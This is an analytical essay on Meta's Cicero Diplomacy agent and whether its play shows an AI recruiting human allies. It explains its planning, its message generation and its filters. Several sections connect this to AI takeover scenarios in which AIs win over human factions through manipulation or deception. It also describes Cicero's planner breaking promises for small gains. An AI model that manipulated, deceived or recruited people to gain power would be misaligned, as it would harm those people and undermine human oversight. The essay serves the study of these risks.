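# Meta's Cicero in Diplomacy as evidence about AI recruiting human allies

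## Diplomacy, Cicero and the question of human allies

Cicero is an AI agent that plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe and bargain privately with one another before they move. A research team at Meta, Facebook's owner, built it and in 2022 entered it anonymously in an online league of human players. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues reported in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (*Science*, 2022) that Cicero scored more than double the average of its human opponents.

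Cicero's result matters outside the hobby because nobody gets far in Diplomacy without help from rivals, who all know that the rules don't penalize broken promises. Its games are therefore relevant to the worry that a more capable AI might gain power by winning over some people and using their help against the rest. How relevant they are depends on what "help" means in Diplomacy.

### The rules that matter

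Allan Calhamer finished designing Diplomacy in 1954. Each player takes one of seven Great Powers from before the First World War: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The board has 75 regions of land and sea, and 34 of them are supply centres. A power may have one unit, an army or a fleet, for each centre it holds, and the first power to hold 18 centres wins outright. Most games end before that, in an agreed draw or at a fixed date. The game has no dice, and chance plays no part after the players draw their countries.

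In each turn, players talk and then write secret orders for all their units. The orders take effect at the same moment, so nobody can wait to see whether a partner has kept a bargain. Two turns, spring and autumn, make up a game year. After the autumn turn, each power counts its centres and adds or removes units to match. Capturing a centre from another power therefore adds a unit to one side and removes one from the other. In *Introduction to Diplomacy*, Calhamer (1975) gave the example of a player with five units at war with a neighbour who has four. If the first player takes one of the neighbour's centres, the balance becomes six to three.

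All units are equally strong, and only one can stand in a region. If an army moves alone against a single defender, both stay where they are. A unit can break this standoff with an order called support, giving up its own move to add its strength to another unit's move or defence. *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008), the official rulebook from Wizards of the Coast, gives the example of a German army in Burgundy and two French armies next door, in Marseilles and Gascony. An attack from Marseilles alone fails, but if Gascony supports it, France has two armies against one and the German army must retreat.

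Now suppose that France has no army in Gascony, but England has one in Belgium, which also borders Burgundy. A unit can support another player's unit, so the English army can give the same support, and the German army must retreat just as before. France gains a region, while England uses an army's turn and gains no ground. The English player may have agreed because the French player promised something in return or argued well, or because a weaker Germany suited England anyway and no argument was necessary. The orders on the board look the same in either case.

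The rules also require partners to coordinate exactly, because support fails unless it matches the move the other player orders. If an English army in Belgium supports a French attack from Marseilles into Burgundy and the French army goes somewhere else, the English order is wasted. A German army in the Ruhr can also cancel the English support by attacking Belgium, even if that attack fails. Partners must therefore tell each other what they intend to do, which gives each the information needed to betray the other.

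Players accept that risk because each starts heavily outnumbered. Six powers begin with three units and Russia with four, so a typical player has 3 of the 22 units and the other six players have 19. Twelve of the 34 centres start empty, and most players go for those first. An even split of all 34 would give each player just under five. A player with five needs thirteen more to win outright, and must take them all from other players. A player can sometimes capture a centre alone, if an opponent leaves it open or guesses wrong about where an attack will come. But Bakhtin and colleagues explain that players often cannot make effective progress on their own against a competent defence.

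### Agreements that nobody enforces

Players mostly negotiate in pairs, and in the online games that Cicero played, all talk was private and one-to-one. They can discuss anything, including planned orders, truces and rumours about a third player, but nothing they say is binding. The rulebook's example of a blocked advance even includes a Russian player who falsely told Germany that he would move out of Prussia.

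A stab is an attack on a player with whom the attacker has an agreement. Calhamer did not object to stabbing in principle, but he advised players never to do it for the sake of a single unit, and to do it only when the victim could not hit back. He also thought that a player does better with breakable alliances than with none, partly because some of them will hold and partly because a player without allies makes the others nervous and invites a first strike. The pacts he rated most highly require little trust. For example, Germany and Russia might agree to keep out of the border regions that contain no supply centres. A player who breaks that agreement gains no supply centre on the first turn, and the other has time to respond.

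Cooperation in Diplomacy can rest on persuasion, self-interest, or a mixture that the players themselves might struggle to separate. Players can also use it to divide their opponents. They tend to gang up on whoever is ahead, and Calhamer noted that a leading player who wants to survive tries to keep the opposition split, often by courting the smaller powers. He called this divide and conquer. *The Game of Diplomacy*, a guide for players, says that in more complex games several countries try to play their neighbours off against one another, and some profit from other countries' wars.

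Full-press Diplomacy allows players to negotiate freely in private. In the no-press variant, players submit orders without talking, though they can still support one another's units. Most machine-learning work before Cicero dealt with no-press. Cicero played full-press in a fast online format called blitz, where each round of negotiation lasts five minutes and games finish within about two hours. The official tabletop rules allow 30 minutes of talk before the first turn and 15 before each later one, so blitz players have less room for long persuasion and less time to examine what a stranger has written.

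### What Cicero was

Cicero combined a language model with a planner. The language model, trained on messages from human games, wrote to the other players, while the planner predicted what those players would do and picked Cicero's moves. Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, Cicero played 40 blitz games on webDiplomacy.net against 82 people. It sent 5,277 messages in about 72 hours of play, or roughly 130 a game. According to Meta's announcement, *CICERO* (2022), it could do nothing except play Diplomacy.

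Earlier game-playing programs had no use for messages. Chess and Go are two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, so neither side has any reason to help the other or to believe an offer of help. Two-player poker has the same structure, and even a full table offers few chances to cooperate. Bakhtin and colleagues write that communication "has no value" in these games. A program can practise against copies of itself until it has a strategy that no opponent can expect to beat, whoever the opponent is and whatever they think of the program.

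Diplomacy is just as competitive among all seven players, because the number of centres is fixed, but any two of them can gain together. France and England can both grow at Germany's expense, so each has something to offer the other and a reason to listen. A player's result therefore depends on whether the other six help, stay out of the way or join the other side. Cicero could not win them over with strong moves alone if those moves looked treacherous or made no sense to them. It also had to earn some trust in a game that, according to the paper, encourages players to trust no one.

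### Why anyone worries about recruited humans

A standard objection to stories of AI takeover is that software has no body, so it would need people to do things like rent buildings and sign contracts. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay by Holden Karnofsky on his blog Cold Takes, answers that AIs could get people to do these things through manipulation, deception, threats, or sincere promises of good treatment once the AIs are in charge. Human allies might then rent servers and acquire property in their own names, which would make it hard for the authorities to notice anything wrong. Karnofsky's argument assumes AIs very different from Cicero, with roughly human research and planning abilities, in very large numbers and coordinating with each other.

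The version of the argument closest to Diplomacy is about factions. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, looked at how small European expeditions came to dominate much larger societies in the sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with around 500 men. By the final assault on the Aztec capital, he had about 1,000 Spanish troops and somewhere between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, many from peoples who resented Aztec rule. The Spanish later betrayed these allies. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI takeover might look less like humans against robots than like one group of humans with AI advisers fighting another group, with the advisers somehow in charge at the end. He cautions that he is no historian and that a few cases prove nothing about AI.

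At most, the history shows that a small group of humans can rise by exploiting other people's quarrels. It doesn't show whether a machine could do the necessary negotiating. Cicero might help answer that question, since it negotiated with people who had their own interests and were free to refuse it. Meta's website for the project includes a demonstration in which Cicero uses its relationships with other players to keep an ally in check. But that is only one example, and "Cicero had allies" is a less precise claim than it sounds.

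### What would count as recruiting an ally

From here on, recruiting an ally means getting another player to take an action that helps the recruiter and that the player would not otherwise have taken. The English army in Belgium shows why the last condition matters. If the English player had already decided to weaken Germany and would have supported the French attack whatever France wrote, France benefited but did not recruit an ally. If England had meant to keep that army at home and changed the order after an exchange of messages, France recruited an ally, at least for a turn. Getting a player to send an army to a different front instead of attacking also counts, because being left alone is often the most valuable help in Diplomacy.

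Under this definition, an ally need not be deceived, and may benefit from the deal and know exactly what is going on. Whether Cicero was honest with its partners is disputed, but an AI that changes what people do has recruited them even if it told them the truth.

The definition does require a comparison with something that did not happen, and game records alone do not provide it. To argue from Cicero's results to the worry about human factions (groups of people with their own interests, who can help or oppose an AI), one has to establish four things.

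1. People helped Cicero. They supported its units, kept truces with it or moved against its enemies, and did so more than they would for an ordinary player. Meta's announcement claims that people "often favored working with CICERO over other human participants". A high score does not show this, because a player can also do well by choosing better moves.

2. Cicero's messages caused the help. Players in no-press games can support one another without exchanging a word, so some cooperation would have come Cicero's way even if it had kept silent. The cleanest test would be to play the same position many times, with the messages and without them, and compare what the neighbours order. Jonathan Gratch, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California who studies negotiation agents, raised a related doubt when the results came out. In a press report republished by USC ICT, the university's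 Institute for Creative Technologies, he called the work impressive but questioned how much the dialogue, as opposed to the planning, had contributed to its success.

3. The help produced the wins. Cicero could have talked a neighbour into a favour that made no difference to the final count of centres, or collected favours mainly in games that it was winning anyway.

4. The result carries over to situations that are not games of Diplomacy. Cicero's opponents had agreed to play by fixed rules, knew what every other player wanted and expected to be lied to. If they trusted the wrong neighbour, they lost a two-hour game. A faction outside the game has more at stake and more time to check, and it may have no reason to deal with an AI in the first place. On the other hand, it may not be expecting a stab.

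## How Cicero predicted other players and chose its moves

Self-play, in which a program practises against copies of itself, is much less reliable in Diplomacy than in chess. A strategy's success depends on whether neighbouring players cooperate with it, and there may be many workable ways to cooperate, of which people use only a few.

A program that trains only with other programs may fail to coordinate support orders with people. Suppose France and Germany both want to attack a third player. One has to move and the other has to support, and either arrangement works as long as both pick the same one. The programs will settle on one arrangement in training. If people have settled on the other, the program's supports will fail when it plays with them, and it will look like an unreliable neighbour.

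### What happened without human data

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained an agent called DORA only on games it played against itself. They tested it on France against Austria, a popular two-player variant on the ordinary map, inviting top players of the variant and letting them practise against DORA first. DORA won all 13 of its games as Austria and averaged 73% of the score as France, the harder side to play.

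By contrast, the seven-player version of DORA scored below an equal share when the other six players were not copies of it. In no-press games against six copies of SearchBot, an older program that had learned from human games, one DORA averaged about 11%, while an equal share among seven is 14.3%. One SearchBot among six DORAs averaged only 1.1%, so DORA was clearly strong when most of the players were copies of it. The team also trained a second DORA from a different random start, and each of the two scored between 3% and 8% against six copies of the other.

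Those opponents were all programs. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports a 200-game no-press tournament in which each game had one program and six humans. DORA averaged 13% over 50 games and ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games. Two versions of a newer agent, Diplodocus, averaged 27% and 26%. They were trained much like DORA, but with a penalty for straying too far from human play.

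DORA's 13%, with a standard error of 3 points, is an ordinary result, but it is far weaker than its performance in the two-player game, where it beat the best players. Three expert players reviewed the tournament games without knowing which agent was which. One complained that DORA attacked too many people at once without considering that they would turn against it, and another thought it failed to allow for vindictiveness. But the experts also found blunders that had nothing to do with cooperation, so clashing conventions probably don't explain all of DORA's weakness.

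Programs trained only to imitate human moves often play worse than the humans they imitate, as Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) observed in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. For example, a chess program trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 seems to play below their level in all but the fastest games. DORA had the opposite weakness, correctly predicting only 29.1% of people's orders in no-press games. Cicero needed to predict people about as well as an imitator does, but play better than one.

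### A first guess from human games

Cicero began by predicting what a human would do in each player's position. This prediction, called the anchor policy, came from a language model that Meta's team had trained on webDiplomacy.net games to write players' orders as text. The model's input included the board, recent orders and all the messages Cicero had sent or received. A new message could therefore change the prediction immediately, and Cicero planned again whenever it sent or received one.

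A player often has more than 10²⁰ legal combinations of orders in a turn, far too many to compare. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) describes how Cicero narrowed them down. For each player, it drew 30 actions, or full sets of orders, from the anchor policy and 30 from a second policy, trained by self-play, that could find strong moves people tend to miss. It then kept the 35 that the anchor policy rated most likely. Actions that seemed too unlikely for a human, given the conversation, therefore tended to drop out before planning began.

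The anchor policy alone would have been a poor guide, partly because people could fool it. Brown and colleagues give an example in which the agent plays England. The imitation model gave a 94% probability to sending an army by sea to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, which suited Russia much better. England had not agreed to this, but the model now gave Belgium an 85% probability. In human games, players mostly write that kind of thanks after a real agreement, so the model had learned that the thanks and the move go together, but not that the agreement causes both. An opponent who worked this out could have steered the agent's moves by thanking it for agreements it had never made.

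### Weighing habit against advantage

Cicero corrected the first guess with a planning method called piKL. The method assumes that each player wants a good score but also tends to behave as people usually do in that position. For a player with policy π, it writes this as

U = u − λ·KL(π‖τ)

Here u is the score that the player can expect, given what the others do. It comes from a value function, a neural network that estimates every player's final score from a position. τ is the anchor policy. KL(π‖τ), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far π departs from τ. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as π puts more weight on actions that are unlikely under τ. The number λ sets the size of the penalty for that departure. A player with λ near zero goes for the best score, but as λ becomes very large, the player does what the anchor policy predicts.

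Each player's best policy depends on the policies of the others, so piKL works towards an answer in rounds. In each round it calculates Q(a), the expected score from action a against the others' average behaviour so far, and then gives each action a probability proportional to

τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

It averages the result with those of all earlier rounds and repeats. Under the formula, if one action is worth λ more than another, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of e, or about 2.7, compared with the anchor policy.

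piKL's prediction of whether a player will keep a promise can depend heavily on λ, which sets how strongly the player is assumed to follow habit, as represented by the anchor policy. Suppose a player has promised to leave a neighbour alone. The anchor policy gives 80% to keeping the promise and 20% to a stab, and the value function puts the stab ahead by 0.02, or 2 percentage points of final score. If those values stay fixed and λ is 0.3, the advantage hardly matters, and piKL predicts that the player keeps the promise about 79% of the time. If λ is 0.01, the odds of a stab rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and the predicted chance of keeping the promise drops to 35%.

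Nobody knows the right λ for an online stranger, so in each round Cicero drew one of six values for each player, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.001 to 0.3. The Diplodocus paper, which introduced this variant, suggests treating each value as a type of player, some habitual and others opportunistic. In the example, an even mix of the six types keeps the promise about 43% of the time, compared with the 80% that imitation alone would predict.

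Cicero also adjusted λ to the situation. It raised all the λ values when its estimates of the final score varied widely, because the team had an informal impression that people care less about small advantages in volatile positions. On the first turn it multiplied them by ten, so that it would predict and play the range of openings that humans use. The worked example leaves out both adjustments.

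If the anchor policy treats all actions as equally likely, piKL reduces to quantal response equilibrium, a standard model in economics of imperfect players who make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. With the human anchor, piKL also reflects that people make some mistakes, and some good moves, much more often than others.

Jacob and colleagues tested the method on no-press Diplomacy. With λ at 0.1, their piKL agent predicted people's orders about as accurately as pure imitation did, and scored 1.4 times as much as imitation when playing against six imitation programs. With λ at 0.001, which pulled it only mildly towards human habits, the agent scored higher and predicted orders more accurately than planning without any anchor. A related method predicted human moves better than imitation in chess and Go, but Jacob and colleagues found no clear gain in accuracy over imitation in Diplomacy.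 Because their games had no messages, they did not test how well piKL could use what people wrote to each other.

### Planning with one player at a time

The simplest way to use piKL would be to run it for all seven players at once, as Diplodocus did in no-press Diplomacy. In full-press Diplomacy, this would give the predicted players information that the real ones don't have. For example, if Cicero is playing Italy and discusses a move to Venice with Austria, France hasn't seen those messages and can't respond to them. Cicero would mispredict France's moves if it assumed that France could.

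Cicero therefore planned separately with each of the other six players. With Austria, for example, it built anchor policies for itself and Austria from their conversation. It then ran 256 rounds of piKL between the two, and in each round a faster model filled in plausible orders for the other five players. The value function scored the resulting position. This gave Cicero a prediction of Austria's orders that reflected both what Austria had written and what would serve Austria's interests.

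This was also Cicero's only defence against lies, as it had no separate step for judging whether a message was deceptive. When a player made the kind of promise people usually keep, the anchor policy gave the promised move a higher probability. If breaking the promise would benefit the player enough, piKL then lowered that probability.

Predicting the six other players separately leaves out the deals they make with each other. Suppose Cicero thinks France is equally likely to move to the Ruhr or Munich, and Germany is equally likely to support a French move to either. If Cicero treats these choices as independent, it will predict that the support matches the move only half the time. Real players who had talked in messages Cicero could not see would match them far more often.

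To restore such links, Cicero drew 1,000 combinations of orders from its separate predictions, giving more weight to those whose orders appeared together more often in a model of joint play than they would by chance. If France and Germany matched 90% of the time in that model, each matching combination would get a weight of 1.8 and each mismatch a weight of 0.2. Mismatches would then fall from half of the forecast to a tenth, though the forecast would still not show whether France was going to the Ruhr or Munich.

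### Cicero's own choice

Cicero then chose its own orders. It compared its candidate actions by calculating

u(a) + λ log τ(a)

and played the one with the highest total. Here u(a) is the expected score against the weighted forecast, and τ(a) is the probability that a human in Cicero's seat would have played that action after the same conversations. The formula is the piKL utility again, applied to an action that a player takes with certainty. For its own choice, however, Cicero set λ at 0.003, which is close to the second-lowest of the six values it used to predict other people.

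If Cicero is the player who made the promise, the anchor policy again gives 80% to keeping it and 20% to the stab. Cicero breaks the promise once the gain exceeds 0.003 × ln 4, which is 0.0042, or about 0.4 points of expected score. The stab in the example gains 2 points, so Cicero would choose it every time, although it would predict a 43% chance that another player in the same position would keep the promise.

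A threshold of 0.4 points is low. Cicero's games divided the score in proportion to the square of each player's supply centres. When six players hold five centres each and the seventh holds four, a player with five who takes one from another gains about 6 points if the game ends there. The threshold set by habit is about a fifteenth of that gain. It also rises slowly as the stab becomes more unusual, reaching only about 1.4 points for a stab that one human in a hundred would have made.

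Bakhtin and colleagues explain in the *Science* paper that the small λ let Cicero deviate from the most human-like action when that action was a poor one, which is reasonable for an agent trying to win. But the formula has no term for broken promises. Cicero tended to keep its word to the extent that people in the same conversation tended to keep theirs, and only when the alternatives were about equally good. When the promised move was also the best one, keeping the promise required no restraint. The formula can't show how often Cicero had something to gain by breaking a promise, because that depends on the games it played.

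### One offer, three replies

Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate the process with a position in which Cicero, playing France, is stuck in a fight with England that both would do better to end. Cicero has just proposed ending it so that England can concentrate on Russia and France on Italy. The researchers compare three possible replies.

In the first, England agrees to take its fleet out of the English Channel if France's fleet goes back to the North Atlantic. Cicero now gives an 85% chance that England will withdraw to the North Sea. It pulls its own fleet back as agreed and starts moving armies away from the coast.

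In the second, England refuses, because France has been fighting it all game and might stab it again. Cicero now puts the chance of an English attack at about 90%. Its fleet attacks Edinburgh, and its armies stay on the coast to defend.

In the third reply, England sets a trap by agreeing only if France also moves its units out of Kiel and Holland. Cicero's planner rejects those moves because they would leave France too exposed. Cicero still pulls the fleet back to the North Atlantic but keeps its armies on the coast.

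The third case shows why the planner mattered. An imitation model might well have gone along with a friendly message that proposed specific moves, as it did when Russia thanked England for an imaginary agreement. Cicero agreed to the part of the deal it could safely accept and declined the rest.

These three replies all come from one position that the researchers chose to explain the system, so they don't show how often Cicero read people correctly. They also mainly show the human influencing Cicero, since England's words changed what Cicero predicted and did. Cicero would have recruited an ally only if its own words had changed England's orders. The planner could identify a truce that England had good reason to accept, which is useful to know before making an offer. But if England already wanted a truce, it might have pulled back whatever Cicero said.

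### A value function that never read a message

Every step of the planning relied on the value function, so errors in it carried over into Cicero's choice of moves. Training it on the results of human games would have been difficult, because Brown and colleagues had only about 100,000 games and a final result is a very noisy guide to how good a position was several years earlier in the game. Self-play can generate as many games as computing time allows, but DORA had shown that it can also drift into a style of play that people don't share. The values would then be accurate for that style but not for games with people.

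To address this, the team also used the human anchor during training. In each simulated turn, the program started from a human model's prediction of how all seven players would act together and shifted that prediction towards actions with better expected scores, with λ at 0.03. It sampled orders, moved to the next position and trained the value function on the scores it now expected. The policy improved during training, but the human model used as its anchor stayed fixed.

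These simulated players did not exchange messages, because simulating their conversations would have taken an enormous amount of computation. The team relied instead on signs of negotiation in people's orders. When a French army moves to Munich and a German army supports it there, the two players have probably made a deal. A model trained on both players' orders together can learn this pattern from the orders alone, so the simulated players in effect coordinated as though they had talked.

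Cicero's value function was trained to expect players to coordinate, which is the right assumption for a game among people who talk all the time. Brown and colleagues tested it by having an agent play six imitation programs that coordinated their orders. The agent averaged 55% with Cicero's value function and 47% with an older one that assumed players act independently. Against programs that did act independently, the older one did better, by 26% to 22%. The comparison did not involve any people.

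The value function took the board and recent orders as input, but not the players' messages. It therefore gave the same value to two games with the same position and recent moves, even if Germany was a devoted partner in one and had been sending angry messages in the other.

### No plan for the relationship

Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge the design's main limit. Cicero reasoned about dialogue only in terms of what players would do on the current turn, and "did not model" how its messages might affect a relationship over the rest of the game.

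Cicero did take some account of the past. The anchor policy had the earlier messages as input, so if Cicero stabbed Austria in spring and Austria complained, the forecast for autumn could reflect that. The value function may also have captured some of the harm an attack usually does to the attacker, since it learned from human-like play in which players can respond to recent orders. But when Cicero was deciding whether to stab Austria, it had no estimate of how much that particular player trusted it, or of what that trust might be worth three years later.

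The same limit applied to building trust. A human player might help Germany now, at some disadvantage to themselves, in the hope of a favour in 1905. Cicero could make the same move, but only because it scored well in that turn's calculation. Its planner also could not plan a series of messages to turn two neighbours against each other over several years.

Recruiting an ally for a single turn requires only a well-timed proposal that changes one order, and Cicero's planner was suited to finding proposals that another player might accept. If Cicero also kept allies for long stretches, it did so by deciding anew each turn that cooperation was still in its interest, helped by whatever its language model had learned about how people stay on good terms.

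## How Cicero turned a plan into messages to a possible ally

Cicero's planner worked with orders and probabilities, but the other players saw only its messages and, at the end of the turn, its moves. To get a neighbour's help, Cicero had to put the relevant part of its plan into words. Bakhtin and colleagues give an example in which Cicero, playing Austria, plans to move an army from Vienna to Bohemia with support from an Italian army in Tyrolia. It writes to Italy to suggest working together, saying that both could grow quickly if Italy supports the move. Italy asks for support into Bulgaria in return, and Cicero agrees and names the unit that will give it.

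Any Diplomacy player might write those messages. The hard part was getting a language model to generate requests for the specific help Cicero's plan required.

### The language model

Meta's team started with a 2.7-billion-parameter language model trained on internet text, then trained it further on games from webDiplomacy.net. The site supplied 125,261 games, of which 40,408 included conversations, with about 12.9 million messages in all. The model learned to predict each message from what its sender could see, including the board, recent orders and the sender's conversations with all six other players.

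A model trained this way imitates weak players as readily as strong ones. Brown and colleagues therefore included each sender's skill rating in the training data, on a scale from one to five, and set it to five when Cicero played. For opening messages, the model had no conversation to continue, so the team inserted two messages by Diplomacy experts, addressed to other players, as examples of style. In one sample, Austria tells Turkey that nobody expects the two of them to ally, and offers help with Rumania or Sevastopol. In a blind comparison of 121 pairs of messages, participants preferred the version written with the samples 73% of the time, so some of Cicero's early friendliness came from the experts' examples.

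The model needed an intent to determine which move a message proposes, in addition to the ratings and samples that affect how the message sounds. An intent is the set of planned orders for the sender and recipient on which the model bases a message.

### Labelling old messages with plans

To learn how messages relate to intents, the model needed millions of examples that paired the two. The human games contained the messages, but players hadn't recorded what they had in mind when they wrote them.

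The team did not label messages with the orders that players eventually submitted, because players sometimes lie or change their plans after later messages. Suppose England promises to support a French army into Holland and then attacks France. If the promise were labeled with the attack, the model would learn that people who plan an attack write friendly promises.

The team trained a separate model to predict orders from conversations and used its predictions as labels. To keep lies out of this model's training data, they estimated how likely each turn was to draw a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" at the start of the next one, and removed the 5% with the highest scores.

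They then labelled each message as if the conversation had ended there, by cutting off everything after it and adding an invented exchange in which both players said they had entered their orders. For example, if England asks whether France wants support in Belgium, the label has the French army staying in Belgium with English support. If France answers that the army is moving to Holland and England agrees to support that, the label for England's second message has the army moving to Holland.

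Brown and colleagues checked the labels against 194 messages they had labelled by hand. The predicted orders included the right ones 97% of the time, compared with 77% for the simplest version of the method. Removing the most deceptive turns accounted for only the last four points of that 20-point gain.

The 5% cut applied only to the labelling model. The language model that wrote Cicero's messages still trained on lies, but each lie's label was meant to show the plan the liar had described, regardless of what the liar then did. The language model learned to write messages that matched the plan it received.

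### Choosing what to propose

During a game, Cicero's own part of the intent was the set of orders it would have submitted if the turn had ended at that moment. Bakhtin and colleagues say this maximizes Cicero's honesty, although the plan could still change after Cicero sent a message.

Cicero could ask for help in the recipient's part. It considered an action only if its planner, using piKL, rated the recipient reasonably likely to take it and a model of human conversation rated it reasonably likely to come up at that point. In both cases, "reasonably likely" meant at least a tenth as probable as the most probable action. Among the actions that met both conditions, Cicero chose the one with the highest expected score for itself, assuming that it carried out its own planned orders. If no action met both, it used the one that the model of human conversation rated most likely.

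Suppose Cicero is playing Austria, and its planner gives a 50% chance that Italy's army stays in Tyrolia, a 10% chance that it supports Austria into Bohemia, and a 2% chance that it attacks Germany. The attack would suit Austria best, but Cicero rules it out because its probability is below the 5% threshold. The support is above the threshold, so Cicero asks for it if it is also something people would discuss at this point.

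In this example, Italy probably would not have given the support unasked, so if it agrees, Cicero has probably recruited an ally. But Cicero did not select for such cases, because it ranked actions by their value to itself without accounting for how much a message would change their probability. The planner also gave more weight to actions that were good for the recipient, so many of Cicero's proposals were likely to appeal to the recipient's interests.

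Cicero used that kind of appeal in a test game against one of the paper's authors. Cicero played France, the author played Turkey, and both wanted Tunis. Cicero suggested that Turkey take Serbia and Rome instead. When Turkey called those targets impossible, Cicero listed two fleet moves that would bring Rome within reach, and Turkey conceded. Cicero won the argument by offering Turkey a better alternative, although an author testing the system is not a typical opponent.

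An intent also included orders for later turns, up to the next round of movement. These came from a model that imitates humans rather than from the planner, because the future position was too uncertain to justify the computing time. The planner chose orders for only one turn, although Jonathan Gratch, in the press report republished by USC ICT, praised Cicero for grounding its communication in multistep planning.

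Meta went further in its announcement and claimed that Cicero can work out that it will need a particular player's support later in the game, then craft a strategy to win that player's favour. But Cicero's planner did not look that far ahead, so its messages about later alliances could only imitate the way people write about them.

### What the plan added

To measure what intents contributed, two Diplomacy experts rated messages in 126 situations from human games. They compared Cicero's language model with a version that had no intent and another that had neither an intent nor information about the board.

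| Share of messages that | Conversation only | Board added | Board and intent added |
|---|---|---|---|
| fit the position on the board | 62% | 84% | 87% |
| fit the sender's plan | 76% | 83% | 93% |
| were notably better than an average player's | 21% | 29% | 37% |

Access to the board state accounted for most of the improvement in how well messages fit the position. Intents mattered more for how well messages fit the plan, where they added 12 good messages out of 126. The experts who rated the messages had co-written the paper and picked the situations for being interesting, but they did not know which model wrote each message. They judged whether the messages made sense and read well, so the ratings don't show whether a player would have agreed to anything.

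Even the best version wrote messages that did not fit the state of the board 13% of the time. At that rate, a player who sends 130 messages a game would make about 17 such mistakes. A neighbouring player might forgive one or two, but being asked to make an impossible move is a good reason to choose another ally.

### Filtering the drafts

The ratings were for unfiltered messages. In games, Cicero wrote several drafts and ran them through a series of checks before sending one.

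Cicero's largest check on draft messages looked for nonsense, using 16 classifiers trained to distinguish real messages from damaged copies. The team made the copies by swapping the names of countries or regions, replacing words with a weaker model's guesses, and inventing reasons to follow words like "because". Some classifiers specialized in detecting wrong numbers or misplaced negatives. If any of the 16 rated a draft as likely enough to be nonsense, Cicero discarded it.

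The classifiers caught 83% of the nonsense in a set of 362 messages that experts had marked. In the set used to tune them, 24% of messages were nonsense but the classifiers rejected 63%, so they lost roughly two sensible messages for each nonsensical one they caught. In the league games, they rejected 53% of drafts. The team had worried that this filtering would leave only bland replies such as "ok", but in its tests the median message became only about 7% shorter.

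A second check compared the draft with the intent. Cicero estimated from the conversation how likely it was to carry out its planned orders, first without the draft and then with it. If the draft made those orders noticeably less likely, Cicero rejected it. In a set of 1,013 messages, the check caught 65% of those that contradicted their intent and also rejected 24% of the others. The 65% figure is not very reliable, because only 20 messages contradicted their intent and the team used the same set to choose the rejection threshold.

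Cicero also risked revealing too much. Its intent contained its real plan, so a message to a player it was about to attack might reveal where the attack would come. The value filter was meant to prevent this. Cicero added each of eight drafts to the conversation in turn, predicted the recipient's orders again, and calculated how well its planned move would do against them. If the best and worst drafts differed by at least 0.7 points of expected score, or by a factor of 1.1, it dropped the bottom three and chose at random from the rest. The team set these thresholds so that the filter would apply about 15% of the time.

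This filtering step was the only one in which Cicero estimated how its words would change another player's orders. The estimate was close to the comparison needed to identify a recruited ally, but it compared drafts with each other instead of comparing a message with no message, and it relied on Cicero's prediction of what the player would do. Cicero used the estimates cautiously, discarding the worst drafts without looking for the most persuasive one. When experts compared messages the filter had kept with ones it had dropped, they chose the kept message in 62% of the cases where they had a preference.

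Simpler rules handled the remaining problems. A list of about 100 blocked words and phrases, including "timezone" and "previous game", stopped Cicero from inventing a personal life or discussing games it had never played. The list rejected fewer than 1% of a sample of 1,330 drafts, but it also ruled out some of the small talk people use to get to know each other. Another rule rejected very short messages if they were the first to a player that turn or followed another short one. Other filters blocked insults, web addresses and exact repetitions.

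Some mistakes still got through. In a conversation with one of the paper's authors, Cicero, playing Austria, asked Italy whether it could move an army to Venice. Cicero later wrote that it was not a fan of the move, and Italy pointed out that Cicero had suggested it.

### When to write, and to whom

The team trained another model on human games to decide whether and when Cicero should message each player. On its own, this model would have sent too few messages and missed chances to coordinate, because it imitated average players. The top 5% of players on webDiplomacy.net sent almost 2.5 times as many messages per turn as the average. The model also had no access to Cicero's intents, so it could not take into account whether a plan depended on another player's help.

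Brown and colleagues added two rules about whom Cicero should write to. In the first two years of the game, it tried to write to every player at the start of each turn. Throughout the game, it also tried to write to any partner in its initial plan, meaning a player with whom it would exchange support or transport in either direction, or attack the same opponent. After the first two years, the second rule applied to at least one player on 65.5% of turns but accounted for less than about 16% of Cicero's messages.

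Under the second rule, Cicero contacted a neighbour if its plan included that neighbour's help. This rule is the closest thing in Cicero's design to a policy of seeking allies.

### Six conversations at once

Cicero ran each of its six conversations on a separate machine and used a seventh to update its orders. It took 10 to 30 seconds to write a message, and writing to France did not delay a message to Germany. A person who divides a five-minute turn equally among six players has less than 50 seconds to read, think and type for each one, because entering orders also takes time.

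*On the Diplomacy AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that Cicero had a large advantage because an AI can give all six other players detailed answers for the whole game, which a person cannot. According to the essay, online players treat long, frequent messages as a sign that the sender wants to work with them, because people tend to go quiet before betraying someone. If so, Cicero's messages may have won it some goodwill regardless of their content. The essay bases its view of Cicero largely on one recorded game and its author's experience of playing online.

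Cicero used only part of this capacity. Its games ran for at most 16 rounds of negotiation, so 130 messages come to about eight a round, or slightly more than one for each other player. A quick typist could manage that, but would find it harder to keep it up without neglecting anybody while also working out a good set of orders.

The gap was wider in a later experiment, reported in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024). Over 24 games with ten-minute turns, Cicero sent an average of 205 messages for each country it played, and humans sent 107. Copies of Cicero played most of the countries in those games and also wrote to each other, so the figures don't show how many messages Cicero would send if all the other players were human.

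Using separate machines had a drawback. In an ordinary game, Cicero would restart a draft whenever a new message arrived, but in blitz this could have kept it from ever finishing one. The team therefore let a draft continue unless its intended recipient wrote something new. As a result, Cicero could promise France something just after Germany had sent news that made the promise unwise.

### What an intent left out

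An intent contained orders for Cicero and for the player it was writing to. Cicero could therefore propose that Germany join it in attacking France, since the plan needed only their two sets of orders. But an intent could not represent what Germany should come to believe about France, so Cicero could not start with the aim of making Germany suspicious and then look for messages that would achieve it.

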